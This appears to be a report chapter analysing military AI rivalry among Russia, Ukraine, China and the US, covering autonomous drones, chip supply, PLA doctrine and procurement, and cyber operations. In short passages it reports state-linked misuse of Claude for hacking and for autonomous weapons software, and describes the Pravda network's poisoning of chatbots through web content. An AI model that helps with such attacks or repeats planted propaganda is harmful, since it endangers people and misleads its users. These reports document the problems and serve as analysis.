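Most small attack drones depend on radio to send video to their pilots and receive commands. A jammer blocks these signals by transmitting on the same frequencies. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer compares jamming to drowning out a rapper with a very large speaker or playing another rapper at the same speed.

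"Any advantage you get is temporary," said Thomas Withington, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London. Some Russian drones turn back when they lose the signal, so the officer's unit switches its jammer on and off to keep them circling until they run out of fuel. For a time the unit also sent drones a false order to reconnect to their operators. The drones dropped their existing connection, failed to make a new one and fell. Then the Russians began routing drones around the unit's position.

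Some ways of getting past jamming don't require AI. A drone can trail a fibre-optic cable, though the cable adds weight and shortens flight time. Better satellite navigation also helps. Researchers credit it with making Russian guided bombs much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming (Militarnyi, *Researchers*, 2026).

Software on the drone can also do part of the pilot's work. In the simplest version, a person picks the target and the software only steers the last stretch of the flight. More capable software also navigates without satellite signals or picks the target itself.

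### Lancet, Molniya and Bumblebee

The best-known Russian example is the Lancet, a loitering munition (a drone that can circle until its crew has a target and then dive into it). *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) reports that open-source trackers counted about 2,800 Lancet strikes up to mid-2024. It puts the price of each drone at $30,000 to $35,000, while the targets are often worth millions. Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7%, which is hard to check from outside because trackers rely heavily on videos that the Russian side chooses to publish, and crews have little reason to publish misses.

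It is also unclear how much the Lancet does by itself. Investigators have found Nvidia's Jetson modules, small computers that can run image-recognition software, in the wreckage. One Lancet operator said in an interview that he could switch on a feature called "Ira" for the final approach, and that it "takes over and does the job". Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), thinks "Ira" is probably IRRA. IRRA is software that the Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, uses on its civilian drones to spot forest fires and faults in energy infrastructure.

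Ruzic writes that Russian algorithms select targets without meaningful human review. Bondar's more detailed account of the Lancet contradicts this. In it, a reconnaissance drone finds a possible target, and the crew on the ground selects it and sends the Lancet its coordinates and picture. After ZALA publicised a hit on a fast Ukrainian naval drone, Ukrainian specialists studied the footage and told CSIS that a person had probably steered the weapon until impact.

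A much cruder drone has since overtaken the Lancet in numbers. The Molniya, which reached the front by May 2024, is made of foam and plywood and at first reportedly cost about $300. The pilot locks it onto a target, and if jamming then cuts the link, the software keeps steering. The software follows a patch of the image that moves and stands out from its background, so it cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the later Molniya-2 and 400 Lancets.

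By early 2025 Ukrainian forces had a drone of their own, the Bumblebee, that could finish an attack without a pilot. It was funded by Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who had chaired the American commission on AI and national security. Ruzic counts more than 1,000 combat flights by that spring and thousands since, although these figures don't show how many drones hit their targets. Russian analysts who took captured Bumblebees apart found components of "the highest quality" and warned that the technology "will demonstrate its effectiveness".

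Ukraine and Russia built similar drones because both were countering jammers. These dates give no evidence that Ukraine built the Bumblebee in response to Russia's Lancet.

### A drone with nobody to jam

The V2U is a Russian drone with a range of 40 to 60 kilometres and a warhead of up to three kilograms. Those that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried modems that let an operator communicate with them over mobile phone networks. Those it intercepted in October and November had no means of communication. They navigated using a camera, a laser altimeter and stored terrain data, and their onboard Jetson computer ran YOLOv5, a freely available image-recognition network.

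Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. Her evidence comes from Russian policy documents, official statements and media, more than 150 Telegram channels where engineers and volunteers discuss their work, and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. The later V2U drones have no modem, which is strong evidence that nobody steers them after launch. It is weaker evidence about how they choose targets, since a drone without a modem could fly to programmed coordinates. However, the V2U's computer and software suggest that it does more than that.

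Bondar's most striking example is a May 2025 report that seven V2U drones left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. But V2Us from the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have intervened. She also suggests that the drones keep formation by recognising coloured markings on one another's wings, but says this is an inference. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) says that nobody has yet fielded fully autonomous swarms.

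Sources differ widely on how much Russian drones use AI. *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*, by Sokolov, reports that in August 2025 a source in the Russian defence industry told the state news agency TASS that every new drone model at the front could lock onto targets automatically. Four months later the US Army's Transformation and Training Command, T2COM (2025), called Russia's use of AI-enabled weapons "varied, but insufficient" and said that on the battlefield Russia had mainly used AI to analyse data. Both accounts could be roughly right if simple lock-on is common and drones like the V2U are rare.

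Drones with autonomous guidance may not stay rare. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia attacked Kyiv with such drones on 2 December 2026. Russia had been developing the technology since 2023. Analysts suspect that its recent daytime raids, which are less effective than night raids, serve to train and calibrate these systems.

Ukraine cannot stop a drone without a pilot by jamming a pilot's signal, so it has to confuse the drone's sensors or shoot it down. Rubicon, an elite Russian unit, traces the control signals of Ukrainian drone crews so that artillery can hit them. This probably gives Ukraine another reason to want drones that need less contact with their operators. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has warned that machines may be taking the lead in combat decisions by 2027, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*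 (Kakissis, 2026).

### Why this case is so clear

Few episodes in the history of military AI do as well on the five questions as this one. The people who build and fly these drones say jamming is the reason for the software. The modems disappeared from the V2U within months. Each change counters a particular enemy measure, and the enemy then responds to the change. Without jamming, a human pilot and a radio would be cheaper for most of these drones, and much of this software would probably have come later or not at all.

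Russian and Ukrainian engineers sometimes misjudge each other's technology, but they correct their mistakes within weeks by studying wreckage and failed attacks. Each side is therefore responding mostly to what the other can actually do. China and the United States have no such check on their estimates of each other's military AI, so mistaken estimates could drive a self-reinforcing race between them for years, as they did in the missile build-up.

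The war also changed which military robots Russia built and who built them, though Russia had wanted such machines since at least 2014. In 2021 Kronshtadt, a company that relied on state contracts, was promoting swarms of drones controlled by a single operator. Bondar found no evidence that it ever fielded one, and by August 2025 industry observers expected the company to go bankrupt. Volunteers designed the Molniya in garages, and the state paid for mass production once it had worked in combat. The defence ministry set up Rubicon in August 2024 and a separate branch for unmanned systems in 2025.

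In December 2025 Russia finished its armaments programme for 2027 to 2036. Sokolov says the programme calls for AI in air defence, command systems, robots and strategic nuclear forces. The plans for nuclear forces look more like a response to Russian fears of an American first strike than to drone warfare in Ukraine.

### American chips in Russian drones

Ukrainian military intelligence keeps a public database of foreign parts from captured and wrecked Russian weapons. Bondar picked out 705 drone parts that could support AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. Companies headquartered in the United States made 57% of the processors, 69% of the memory and 38% of the sensors, or about 56% of the total. Chinese companies made less than 9%.

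She included every processor that could in theory run AI, so many of them may have had other uses. Ukraine also has an interest in publicising Western parts, because it wants tighter sanctions. But Russians themselves admit the dependence. In 2025 the founder of the Russian company Delta Computers said, "Unfortunately, for now, we are on foreign chips." That December the company advertised the country's "most powerful AI platform", a server that supports up to 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which the United States bans from export to Russia.

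Kempkey and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that China supplies 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones. The two figures cover different sets of parts and may also count them differently. Bondar classifies a chip by its maker's headquarters, so she counts an American chip as American even if it reaches Russia through a dealer in Hong Kong. She also says China has been the main channel for such chips since 2022. Russia needs American designs and Chinese middlemen, and it has little prospect of replacing either soon. Under its industrial plan, it aims to master 28-nanometre chips by 2030, a technology that dates from 2011.

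### Borrowed models

Bondar concludes that Russia does not compete with the United States and China to build frontier models. Russia's national AI strategy names those two countries as the leaders, describes Russia's access to advanced computing as limited, and concentrates on applications. Russian developers adapt open-weight models from the United States (Llama), France (Mistral) and China (Qwen and DeepSeek). CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* describes how they then run them on closed systems for military use.

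When American and Chinese companies compete by giving away better models, Russia gets those models too. An advance by either country may alarm Moscow, but it also saves Moscow money it would have spent on a response, which fits oddly with the theory of a three-way race.

The government's plans for computing power are also modest. Russia had 0.073 exaflops and wants one exaflop by 2030, almost fourteen times as much. If the target refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about a thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, half the number of similar chips that DeepSeek said it used to train a single model. If it refers to the 64-bit operations used to rate scientific supercomputers, it equals about 15,000 H100s. China's target for 2030 equals about ten million H100s.

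Bondar's finding describes what Russia can do now better than it describes what President Putin wants. In November 2025 he called critical dependence on foreign AI "unacceptable" and ordered the creation of a national AI headquarters to push generative AI into every region and major industry. In February 2026 he set up a presidential commission on AI whose members include the defence minister and the head of the FSB, the security service. One of its tasks is to get Russia its own large language models.

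A centre at Moscow's Higher School of Economics that monitors AI policy for the government puts Russia three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI. Epoch AI estimated that China lagged the United States by seven months on average. Putin's new bodies are a response to American and Chinese progress and to the fear that a dependent country loses its sovereignty, but they don't give the United States or China a reason to hurry.

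Some Russian developers have used closed American models. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) describes a small group of freelancers who, from May 2026, used Anthropic's model Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. They trained an image classifier on battlefield footage from Ukraine to distinguish friendly from enemy equipment. The drones were to choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The developers said they had money from the defence ministry and a state research fund, but Anthropic could not confirm this. The company blocked their accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that its published cases are not typical misuse, so this one does not show how common the practice is. It suggests that even people who build autonomous weapons for Russia may prefer an American tool.

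### Who speeds up because of Russia

Ukraine does. For Russia to be a third runner in the larger race, the United States or China would have to as well.

Americans have clearly learned from the war, but its effect on the Pentagon is harder to find. In June 2025 the White House issued an order titled "Unleashing American Drone Dominance". Bondar says the initiative still needs a practical government-wide plan, and she urges Washington to learn from how Russia links training, industry and the front. Ruzic, who also wants reform, complains that American defence programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment. Western companies have tested their products in Ukraine, largely outside Pentagon programmes, and Ukraine opened a formal scheme for such tests in July 2025. The 2026 National Defense Strategy puts homeland defence and the Western Hemisphere first and China second.

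Britain is a better example of a government that acted. Its drone deliveries to Ukraine rose from 10,000 in 2024 to 100,000 in 2025, and its minister for defence readiness wanted to cut procurement times from six years to two. This was mostly help for Ukraine against Russia rather than a programme to match Russian AI.

There is less evidence about China. Ruzic points to an exercise off Zhuhai in March 2026, in which a swarm of unmanned boats patrolled and intercepted targets, and thinks it reflects ideas that Russia developed in combat. But he acknowledges that he deduced his account of China from outside indicators, and the exercise could owe as much to Ukraine's naval drones, or to Taiwan. He also discusses Wang Ronghui, who wrote in the PLA's newspaper in 2023 and 2025 about "dissipative warfare", a way of wearing an enemy down by acting faster than it can decide. Ruzic thinks Wang hopes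 to exploit slow decision-making in Western militaries.

If the war has sped up China's work on military AI, fear of Russia is probably not the reason. Kempkey and colleagues describe a network in which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea trade battlefield lessons and help one another get parts. In February 2024, Russian and Chinese officials discussed their doctrines for military AI. China can learn from Russia's drones without feeling threatened by them, and what it learns would still increase its military power. American planners might then react to a Chinese advance that began in a small Russian workshop.

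### From Ukraine to a wider race

Kempkey and colleagues ask whether wars like the one in Ukraine, in which at least one side is not a great power, make war between great powers more likely. They are almost certain that such wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. They also think arms-race dynamics will probably intensify, because armed forces that saw drones succeed in Ukraine have moved money into autonomous systems and defences against them. They concede that much of this spending may have little to do with any particular war.

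They are much less sure that a faster race would end in a great-power war, and call the added risk "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". The risk could rise if governments came to think that AI gives an advantage to whoever strikes first, or if AI left them less time to decide in a crisis. Arms races do not reliably lead to war, but past ones were most dangerous between states that were already rivals, as China and the United States are.

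The war in Ukraine offers some reassurance, because cheap drones and constant surveillance mean that massed tank attacks now bring ruinous losses. By Jervis's reasoning, a build-up should tend to die down if defence keeps that advantage. But the war also suggests that numbers matter, and if generals conclude that huge quantities of cheap autonomous machines win wars, each country will want to outproduce its rivals. Kempkey and colleagues cite a RAND assessment that this would favour the industrial powers able to make such machines in bulk, which describes China far better than Russia.

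## 1990s to 2026: plans and attempts to exploit a rival's weaknesses

A country that cannot outproduce a rival can still look for the rival's weak points. Many American analysts believe that China and Russia intend to use AI to exploit such weaknesses, and Russian writers fear the same of the United States. The accusation usually combines three claims: that a state writes doctrine for attacking a rival's weak points, buys tools to do so, and has used them. People often offer evidence for one claim as if it proved all three. An article in a military newspaper shows what an officer thinks, and a tender shows what some office wants to buy, but neither shows that an attack has taken place.

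### Trump cards

In March 1996, while China was firing missiles into the sea near Taiwan, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. The PLA had no reliable way to find or stop them. Thomas (2009), in *The Dragon's Quantum Leap*, lists that confrontation among the main reasons the PLA set out to modernise, along with NATO's 1999 war over Kosovo and the later American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. He writes that American information technology impressed PLA theorists almost to the point of awe.

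Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, reportedly told the PLA to develop whatever its enemy feared most. Chinese writers called such weapons *shashoujian*, translated as "trump card" or "assassin's mace". The term is also an everyday Chinese expression for an athlete's best move or a company's best product, though in English it can sound like the name of a secret programme. China could not expect to match the American carriers for decades, but a missile that could hit one from the mainland might keep them all at a distance. China went on to build ballistic missiles for this purpose, and in 2007 it destroyed one of its own old weather satellites with a missile.

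Carriers and satellites give American forces much of their strength, but depending on them heavily is also a weakness, because those forces would be in trouble if the carriers or satellites failed.

### Nodes and links

System destruction warfare applies this reasoning to a whole military. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes it as a doctrine of paralysing an enemy by striking the nodes that connect its forces, such as communications networks, sensors and command systems. An air defence battery with working missiles can do little once it loses its radar. The Pentagon thinks this doctrine is probably the main theory behind China's way of war. The American-led coalition fought Iraq in much the same way in 1991.

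A newer concept is multi-domain precision warfare, which the Pentagon calls China's "core operational concept". Under it, the PLA wants to use AI to help find the weak points in an enemy's network of forces so that it can strike them precisely.

RAND, an American research organisation, considers such concepts the best indication of how the PLA would fight, because the PLA has no recent wars to study. That is a good reason to read them, but they could still be a poor guide.

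Articles in the PLA's official newspaper show officers using these ideas. In July 2021, a writer in the *PLA Daily* quoted the ancient strategist Sun Tzu, urged commanders to avoid an enemy's strengths and strike its weaknesses, and listed "system nodes" among the targets for drones. The writer's example was Azerbaijan's use of drones against Armenian air defences in 2020. The doctrine also appears in the title of an article on the PLA's news website, *Intelligent Means Reshape the Logic of Breaking Command Nodes*.

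Other articles are much less aggressive. *Understanding the Transformation of Cognition in Intelligentized Warfare* (Zhang and Meng, 2026), published in the same newspaper on 24 November, is mostly about how PLA commanders could think better. Zhang and Meng want software to filter out useless data and estimate the odds of each possible enemy move. They advise commanders to choose a plan that is good enough in the time available, because the best plan keeps changing. They also suggest that AI could infer an opponent's command habits from its communications. But the strike they discuss is on one of the PLA's own command posts, and they hope that soldiers, drones and other headquarters could carry on without it. These officers expect an enemy to attempt system destruction against the PLA too.

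### Dissipative warfare

Wang Ronghui, who has taught at a PLA academy for armoured forces, published articles on "dissipative warfare" in May 2023 and September 2025. K. Tristan Tang summarises both in the Jamestown Foundation's *Dissipative Warfare*.

Wang borrows the concept of entropy, a measure of disorder, from physics. In a war of attrition, each side tries to destroy the other's soldiers, tanks and factories, and the side with more people and industry tends to win. In dissipative warfare, each side tries to keep its own system in order while creating disorder in the other's, until the other can no longer function as a whole. Wang's four principles, in plainer language, are to keep adding order to one's own side, judge how close the enemy is to breaking down, trigger the breakdown, and keep control of the resulting advantage. To do this, a force needs a fast cycle of sensing, deciding,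 acting and evaluating results.

He expects less bloodshed and more political isolation, economic blockade and diplomatic pressure, because nuclear weapons make all-out war too dangerous. He thinks a state can also wage dissipative war in peacetime.

Ruzic claims, more specifically, that Wang hopes to exploit slow Western decision-making, meaning the delays that come from human review, certification and audits. He concludes that Chinese planners are designing their forces around Western rules for AI. He gives no reference for his claim about Wang, but he cites Tang's article and a Chinese textbook on strategy for his next sentence, which is about acting faster than an enemy can review its decisions.

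Tang's summary doesn't mention Western review, certification or audits. Tang does report that Wang wants a fast decision cycle and greater disorder on the enemy's side, and slow Western procedures would help with both, so Ruzic may have drawn a reasonable inference and presented it as Wang's argument. Tang may also have left out a passage in which Wang discusses Western procedures. Unless such a passage is found, the claim that Chinese doctrine targets Western safeguards rests mainly on Ruzic's word.

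Other PLA writers did not see Western forces as slow in battle. In the *PLA Daily* of May 2021, one gave figures for the "OODA loop", an American term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The cycle took about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. If these figures are right, American-led forces became more than 400 times faster in 12 years. (Certification and audits mostly slow down the purchase of weapons, so Ruzic could still be right about that kind of delay.)

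A writer in the *PLA Daily* argued in February 2020 that informatised war has a "human in the loop", while intelligentized war has "data in the loop". The writer thus treated human involvement as a feature of an era. The Chinese theory of stages implies that every army, including the PLA, has to get past this limit.

It is also unclear how much Wang's theory matters inside the PLA. Tang expects the PLA to adopt it to some degree, partly because it fits existing doctrine and partly because the newspaper printed Wang twice. But those two articles were among about 130 on AI that the newspaper's military forum had published since 2023, and Tang found no further public discussion of the idea. The Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare* still lists the theory only as something to watch.

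Six days after Wang's first article, General Wang Haijiang, a much more senior officer who commanded the PLA's forces in western China, wrote about similar themes. He had studied the war in Ukraine and wanted the PLA to combine AI with conventional tactics before any confrontation with the West, Malay Mail (2023) reported. He described a mixture of political, financial, technological, cyber and "cognitive" warfare. His article is better evidence of what PLA leaders want, but it contains less theory.

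### Nine thousand requests

Probasco and her co-authors at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related purchase requests that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024, or about 375 a month. The PLA published them to attract bids from Chinese companies, especially ones that had not worked for it before.

The researchers searched a larger set of procurement documents by keyword and used a small OpenAI model to classify whether each document concerned AI. They had developed this method for *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), an earlier study of Chinese suppliers. The model also translated the documents. The researchers then read many of them and checked the Chinese text of those they analysed.

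The researchers defined AI-related requests broadly, counting software that learns, hardware that might run it, and the collection or labelling of data. The 9,000 requests therefore include some for virtual-reality equipment and database storage. None was for a major weapon. The study concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and the researchers left most requests for robots and drones to later work.

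American ships and submarines featured prominently in the PLA's requests. The PLA wanted software to combine data from many sensors and track surface ships. It also wanted AI to identify submarines by sound and help torpedoes home in on their targets. Sound bends as it passes between warm and cold water, so a submarine can hide beneath a layer where the temperature changes sharply. The PLA asked for models that predict where these layers lie, and for others that learn the ocean's normal background noise so that unusual sounds stand out.

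The same data would help with fishing or weather forecasting. Probasco and colleagues assume a military purpose because the PLA was the buyer. That seems fair, though the PLA might also have wanted the data for weather forecasts.

For space, the PLA asked for algorithms to calculate satellites' orbits and orientation, detect when one leaves its usual path, and interfere with their signals. The researchers are more cautious about these requests because the Chinese word for "target" can simply mean an object that a sensor detects, and some of the "algorithms" may be ordinary orbital mechanics without AI.

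The requests for submarine detection are the best evidence that the PLA is buying AI with the United States in mind. A military has little reason to invest in finding very quiet submarines unless a likely enemy has them. US submarines are generally harder to detect than Chinese ones, and they would be among the greatest dangers to a Chinese fleet invading Taiwan.

One request was for a system that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and use them to produce deepfakes (realistic fake recordings). Another was for a simulator of the tricks used to get people to reveal confidential information. A third, for a tool to test encryption, seems to mention a cipher that Japan's government used from 2003 to 2013. The researchers suspect the PLA may want to read old intercepted messages as well as new ones.

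But the PLA was also buying systems to deal with its own problems. One security system was to have more than 1,000 cameras and 250 drones. Other software would search phones, possibly those of the PLA's own soldiers, for signs of gambling. The PLA also wanted programs to help commanders make decisions, and Probasco and colleagues think it especially values these because it does not trust its officers' judgement.

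### Likeness to American systems

Such decision aids resemble systems other militaries already have. Probasco and colleagues compare them with the American Maven Smart System, Israel's Lavender and Gospel, and Ukraine's Delta. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* also mentions the Joint Fires Network, which American forces in the Pacific use to share information about targets, but mainly to contrast American projects with the PLA's. The American projects tend to concentrate on planning and managing forces, while the PLA also wants to follow foreign news, predict social unrest and influence how an enemy sees events.

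The resemblance is weak evidence that China was reacting to Maven in particular, because any military with too much data and too few analysts would want similar software.

### What a shopping list leaves out

Most of the contracts were small, and many required delivery within three to six months, so they were probably for prototypes. The documents do not show whether any supplier delivered a working product. They also exclude classified purchases, which may well include the PLA's most important ones. China's best submarine-hunting technology is unlikely to appear in public requests to companies new to military work.

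The researchers chose not to count requests by technique or military task, because many covered several at once and others were vague. The "emphasis" on ships, submarines and satellites is therefore their impression from reading a large number of documents. It may be right, but nobody can say whether such requests made up 5% of the total or 50%. Outsiders would struggle to check, since the documents are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to individual ones because of their sensitivity.

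Probasco and colleagues want the United States to get better at concealment and deception and to buy new technology faster. They also want it to keep its controls on chips, since the PLA asked for chips by Nvidia and AMD and for models by DeepSeek. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* makes a similar case, citing requests to install models from leading Chinese companies. These are only recommendations so far, but if Washington follows them because of the PLA's requests, it will be reacting to Chinese procurement.

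### Break-ins and copies

The strongest evidence that AI has been used against rivals concerns espionage. In November 2025 the American company Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations around the world. Claude did most of the work and a few of the attacks succeeded, although its reports of what it had found included passwords that did not work. Anthropic identified the attackers itself, so outsiders depend on its judgement.

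In two larger Chinese campaigns, Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, hackers broke into American telecommunications and other infrastructure. These campaigns show that a state can exploit a rival's networks on a large scale without depending on AI.

Russia also appears to have used AI to spy on Ukraine. In July 2025 Ukraine's cyber response team described malicious software that used a language model to write commands for searching infected computers. The team linked the software, with moderate confidence, to hackers from Russian military intelligence. The language model was Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

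Chinese companies have meanwhile exploited the openness of American AI services. A developer can send a strong model many questions and train a weaker one on the answers, a method called distillation. Companies routinely do this with their own models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using thousands of fake accounts to distill Claude. Anthropic competes with all three. Even if its accusations are correct, they show only that the companies took a shortcut, not that the Chinese state told them to.

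### Feeding the chatbots

Russian propagandists have found a weakness in how chatbots learn. Developers train language models on text from the web, and many chatbots also search the web before they answer. A network of websites known as Pravda publishes enormous numbers of pro-Russian articles in dozens of languages, although few people visit the sites. Researchers suspect that its operators publish the articles so that chatbots will repeat them.

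NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Academic researchers who ran their own tests later that year put the figure at about 5%. Both figures could be roughly right, because NewsGuard asked about specific falsehoods known to come from the network. The academics found that the chatbots mostly went wrong on obscure subjects, where they could find few other sources. NewsGuard sells data to AI companies that want to avoid such errors, so it benefits when those companies are worried about them.

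China has a similar interest in Taiwan, where it has tried to influence elections and is reportedly now using generative AI to do so. This use of AI targets a weaker neighbour, and the United States only indirectly.

### American tests

The United States has reportedly tested Claude Mythos against foreign networks. If so, it has gone beyond planning and buying, but a "test" could mean anything from looking for vulnerabilities to exploiting them. Such a report does not prove that anyone stole or damaged anything.

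American agencies reveal little about their own hacking, while American companies and officials publish a good deal about Chinese and Russian hacking. The public record therefore makes the United States look more restrained than it may be. The best-documented American use of a rival's weakness is its chip controls, which openly take advantage of China's dependence on foreign technology.

### A normal thing for soldiers to do

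Looking for an enemy's weak points is an ordinary part of a soldier's job. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), an American think tank, recommends much the same approach as the Chinese theorists. CSBA's *What It Takes to Win* argues that disrupting or delaying an enemy can be enough to win, and can cost the enemy far more than the attacker. Wang's use of ideas from physics also has an American precedent. *Multi-Domain Entropy* (Douglas, Hodson and colleagues, 2017), published almost six years before Wang's first article, proposed to defeat enemies by creating uncertainty in their systems. This doesn't mean Wang took the idea from that paper, but it does show that the idea is not peculiarly Chinese.

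Earlier Chinese writers borrowed openly from American sources. Wang and Li's *Information Warfare* (1995), which introduced readers of the PLA's newspaper to the subject, quoted a definition from an American general. Some of what Americans read in such texts as signs of Chinese intentions may therefore be American ideas.

Western readers can also find their own worries in Chinese texts. Ruzic wants the Pentagon to approve new technology faster, and when he reads Wang's theory, the weakness he finds is slow approval. *Tension in the South China Sea*, a sponsored article from the Information Professionals Association, goes further, claiming that dissipative warfare is "moving into practice" and using the theory to explain a year of Chinese behaviour towards Japan. Almost any mixture of patrols, trade pressure and propaganda would fit a theory about creating disorder, so the fit proves very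 little. The article also attributes Tang's analysis to Wang, which presents an outsider's account of a Chinese theory as the theorist's own statement.

Some Chinese scholars instead expect AI to help preserve a fragile balance. Jia and Wang (2020) argue in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance* that AI will strengthen the great powers' conventional forces as a deterrent without upsetting nuclear deterrence. Both are civilian academics, so they can't speak for the PLA, but a search for plans of attack would miss their view.

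Having a doctrine does not mean a state can carry it out either, as the Chinese specialists whom Bresnick studied knew well. States also don't attack every weakness they could. China showed in 2007 that it could destroy a satellite, yet no country has ever destroyed another's. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals that American weapons makers need and whose supply China dominates. It suspended the controls within weeks as part of a trade truce. Washington could retaliate, and a threat often stops working once it is carried out.

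### Does it make anybody go faster?

Most of these plans have aims that predate AI. The PLA has wanted to find American carriers since at least 1996 and would presumably still be trying in 2026 without machine learning, though AI gives it a better tool. American efforts to keep submarines quiet are older still. If the PLA gets better at finding submarines, the US Navy will have to respond, probably with quieter submarines, decoys and underwater drones. That would be a self-reinforcing loop in naval technology, and it would give nobody much reason to train a larger language model.

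China and the United States have drawn on each other's ideas about attacking an enemy's system. PLA theorists built a doctrine on lessons from American wars. In December 2020 CNAS's *A Joint Warfighting Concept for Systems Warfare* predicted that "system destruction attacks" would be part of any war between major powers, and called for an American concept of systems warfare in reply. This exchange resembles a self-reinforcing race, but its last step is a think tank's proposal, and countries can respond to each other's ideas many times without changing their budgets.

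Copying models could speed up American companies or discourage them. Suppose a company has eight months to sell a new model before a cheaper rival catches up, and copying cuts this to four. The company may hurry to release the next one. But it will also earn less from each model, which leaves less money for training, and it may keep its best work private. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, helps the copier catch up, but the new model rarely gets far ahead of the one it learned from.

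Cyber operations are more likely to start a self-reinforcing loop, because a government has to respond to a break-in even if it doesn't want a race. Chinese officials were already worried about Mythos, and reports of American tests against foreign networks will worry them more. They can respond by repairing their software, which need not alarm anyone. Building a similar model would cause alarm, because it could be used both to repair Chinese software and to attack foreign networks, and American officials may not be able to tell which use China intends.

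A writer in the *PLA Daily* argued in May 2020 that no great power dares to fall behind in AI, so all of them press on with systems they know to be unreliable, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Faster decisions would also leave an opponent less time to respond and make it more tempting to strike first. The writer also saw a reason for caution. Armed forces routinely try to break into each other's systems, and an algorithm that learns from data can go badly wrong if an enemy has tampered with that data. Each task an army hands to such an algorithm gives its enemies something new to attack, so a commander who takes this risk seriously has a reason to go more slowly whatever the other side is doing.

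## September 2025 to December 2026: a parade, an order to accelerate and a war

On 3 September 2025 China held a military parade in Beijing to mark eighty years since the end of the Second World War. It included wingman drones, which are designed to fly with a crewed fighter, scout ahead of it and fire missiles. Chen counted two wingmen and two other combat drones that had not appeared in public before (*China Unveils New UCAV, CCA Designs In Victory Day Parade*). The state news agency Xinhua wrote that the drones could "collaborate autonomously" (China Daily, 2025).

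In April 2026 the New York Times reported that unnamed Pentagon officials had concluded that the American drone programme was lagging. A few weeks earlier the American company Anduril had begun building its own wingman, the Fury, at a new factory in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. On this account, China advanced and the United States sped up, which would be the first half of a self-reinforcing race.

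### What the parade revealed

How much the parade should have worried Washington depends on whether the drones worked. The Chinese government said that all the equipment on show was in active service, according to Janes (2025). NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, partly relied on that claim in judging that one new stealth drone was probably entering mass production. TWZ's *Glimpses Of China’s New Air Combat Drones Emerge Ahead Of Massive Military*, published shortly before the parade, warned that some of the drones might be mock-ups. Seeing a drone on a truck doesn't show whether its software can fly it in formation. Khrushchev's 1959 boast about mass-produced missiles was just as hard to check from outside.

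American officials also learned less from the parade than the public did. TWZ had already spotted at least five wingman designs in satellite images of the preparations, and Janes notes that several of the drones were already known. The Pentagon has access to better satellite images than a news site does, so any alarm there probably began before September.

Bresnick, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that some Americans now say China is ahead in fielding military AI. He thinks it is impossible to know who is ahead. Officials who tell a newspaper that their programme is lagging may be right, but they may also want money for it. The New York Times story appeared the same month the Pentagon asked Congress for a record sum for drones.

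### Three months early

The American wingman drone programme predates the parade by more than two years. In March 2023 the US Air Force requested $522 million for these drones, according to Defense Daily's *About 17 Percent of NGAD Budget in Fiscal 2024 is for Collaborative*. That September Anduril bought the small North Carolina company that had designed the Fury, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)*. A week before the parade, the US Air Force announced the first flight of the YFQ-42A, a competing American prototype.

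A year before the parade, the Air Force was also already planning to raise spending on developing the drones from $495 million in the 2026 financial year to $1.65 billion in 2027 (Congressional Research Service, 2024). A steep increase in 2027 is therefore not evidence that the parade alarmed anyone.

The parade could still have made Anduril hurry. The company said in 2025 that production in Ohio would begin in July 2026, according to Defense One's *Anduril* (2026). It later moved the target to the second quarter, according to Defense Daily's *Construction Of Anduril’s Arsenal-1 Facilities Underway; Production Of Fury Ahead*. Production started on 23 March, three months ahead of the original date but only nine days before the second quarter began.

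Starting production was also a smaller step than it may seem. Anduril was already building the Fury in small numbers in California, according to FlightGlobal. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins* (2026) describes a sparse building with 22 workstations, about 30 workers on the first batches and no robots. The company celebrated its first Ohio-built drone in July, according to WYSU's *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (2026). It had originally planned to start building them that month.

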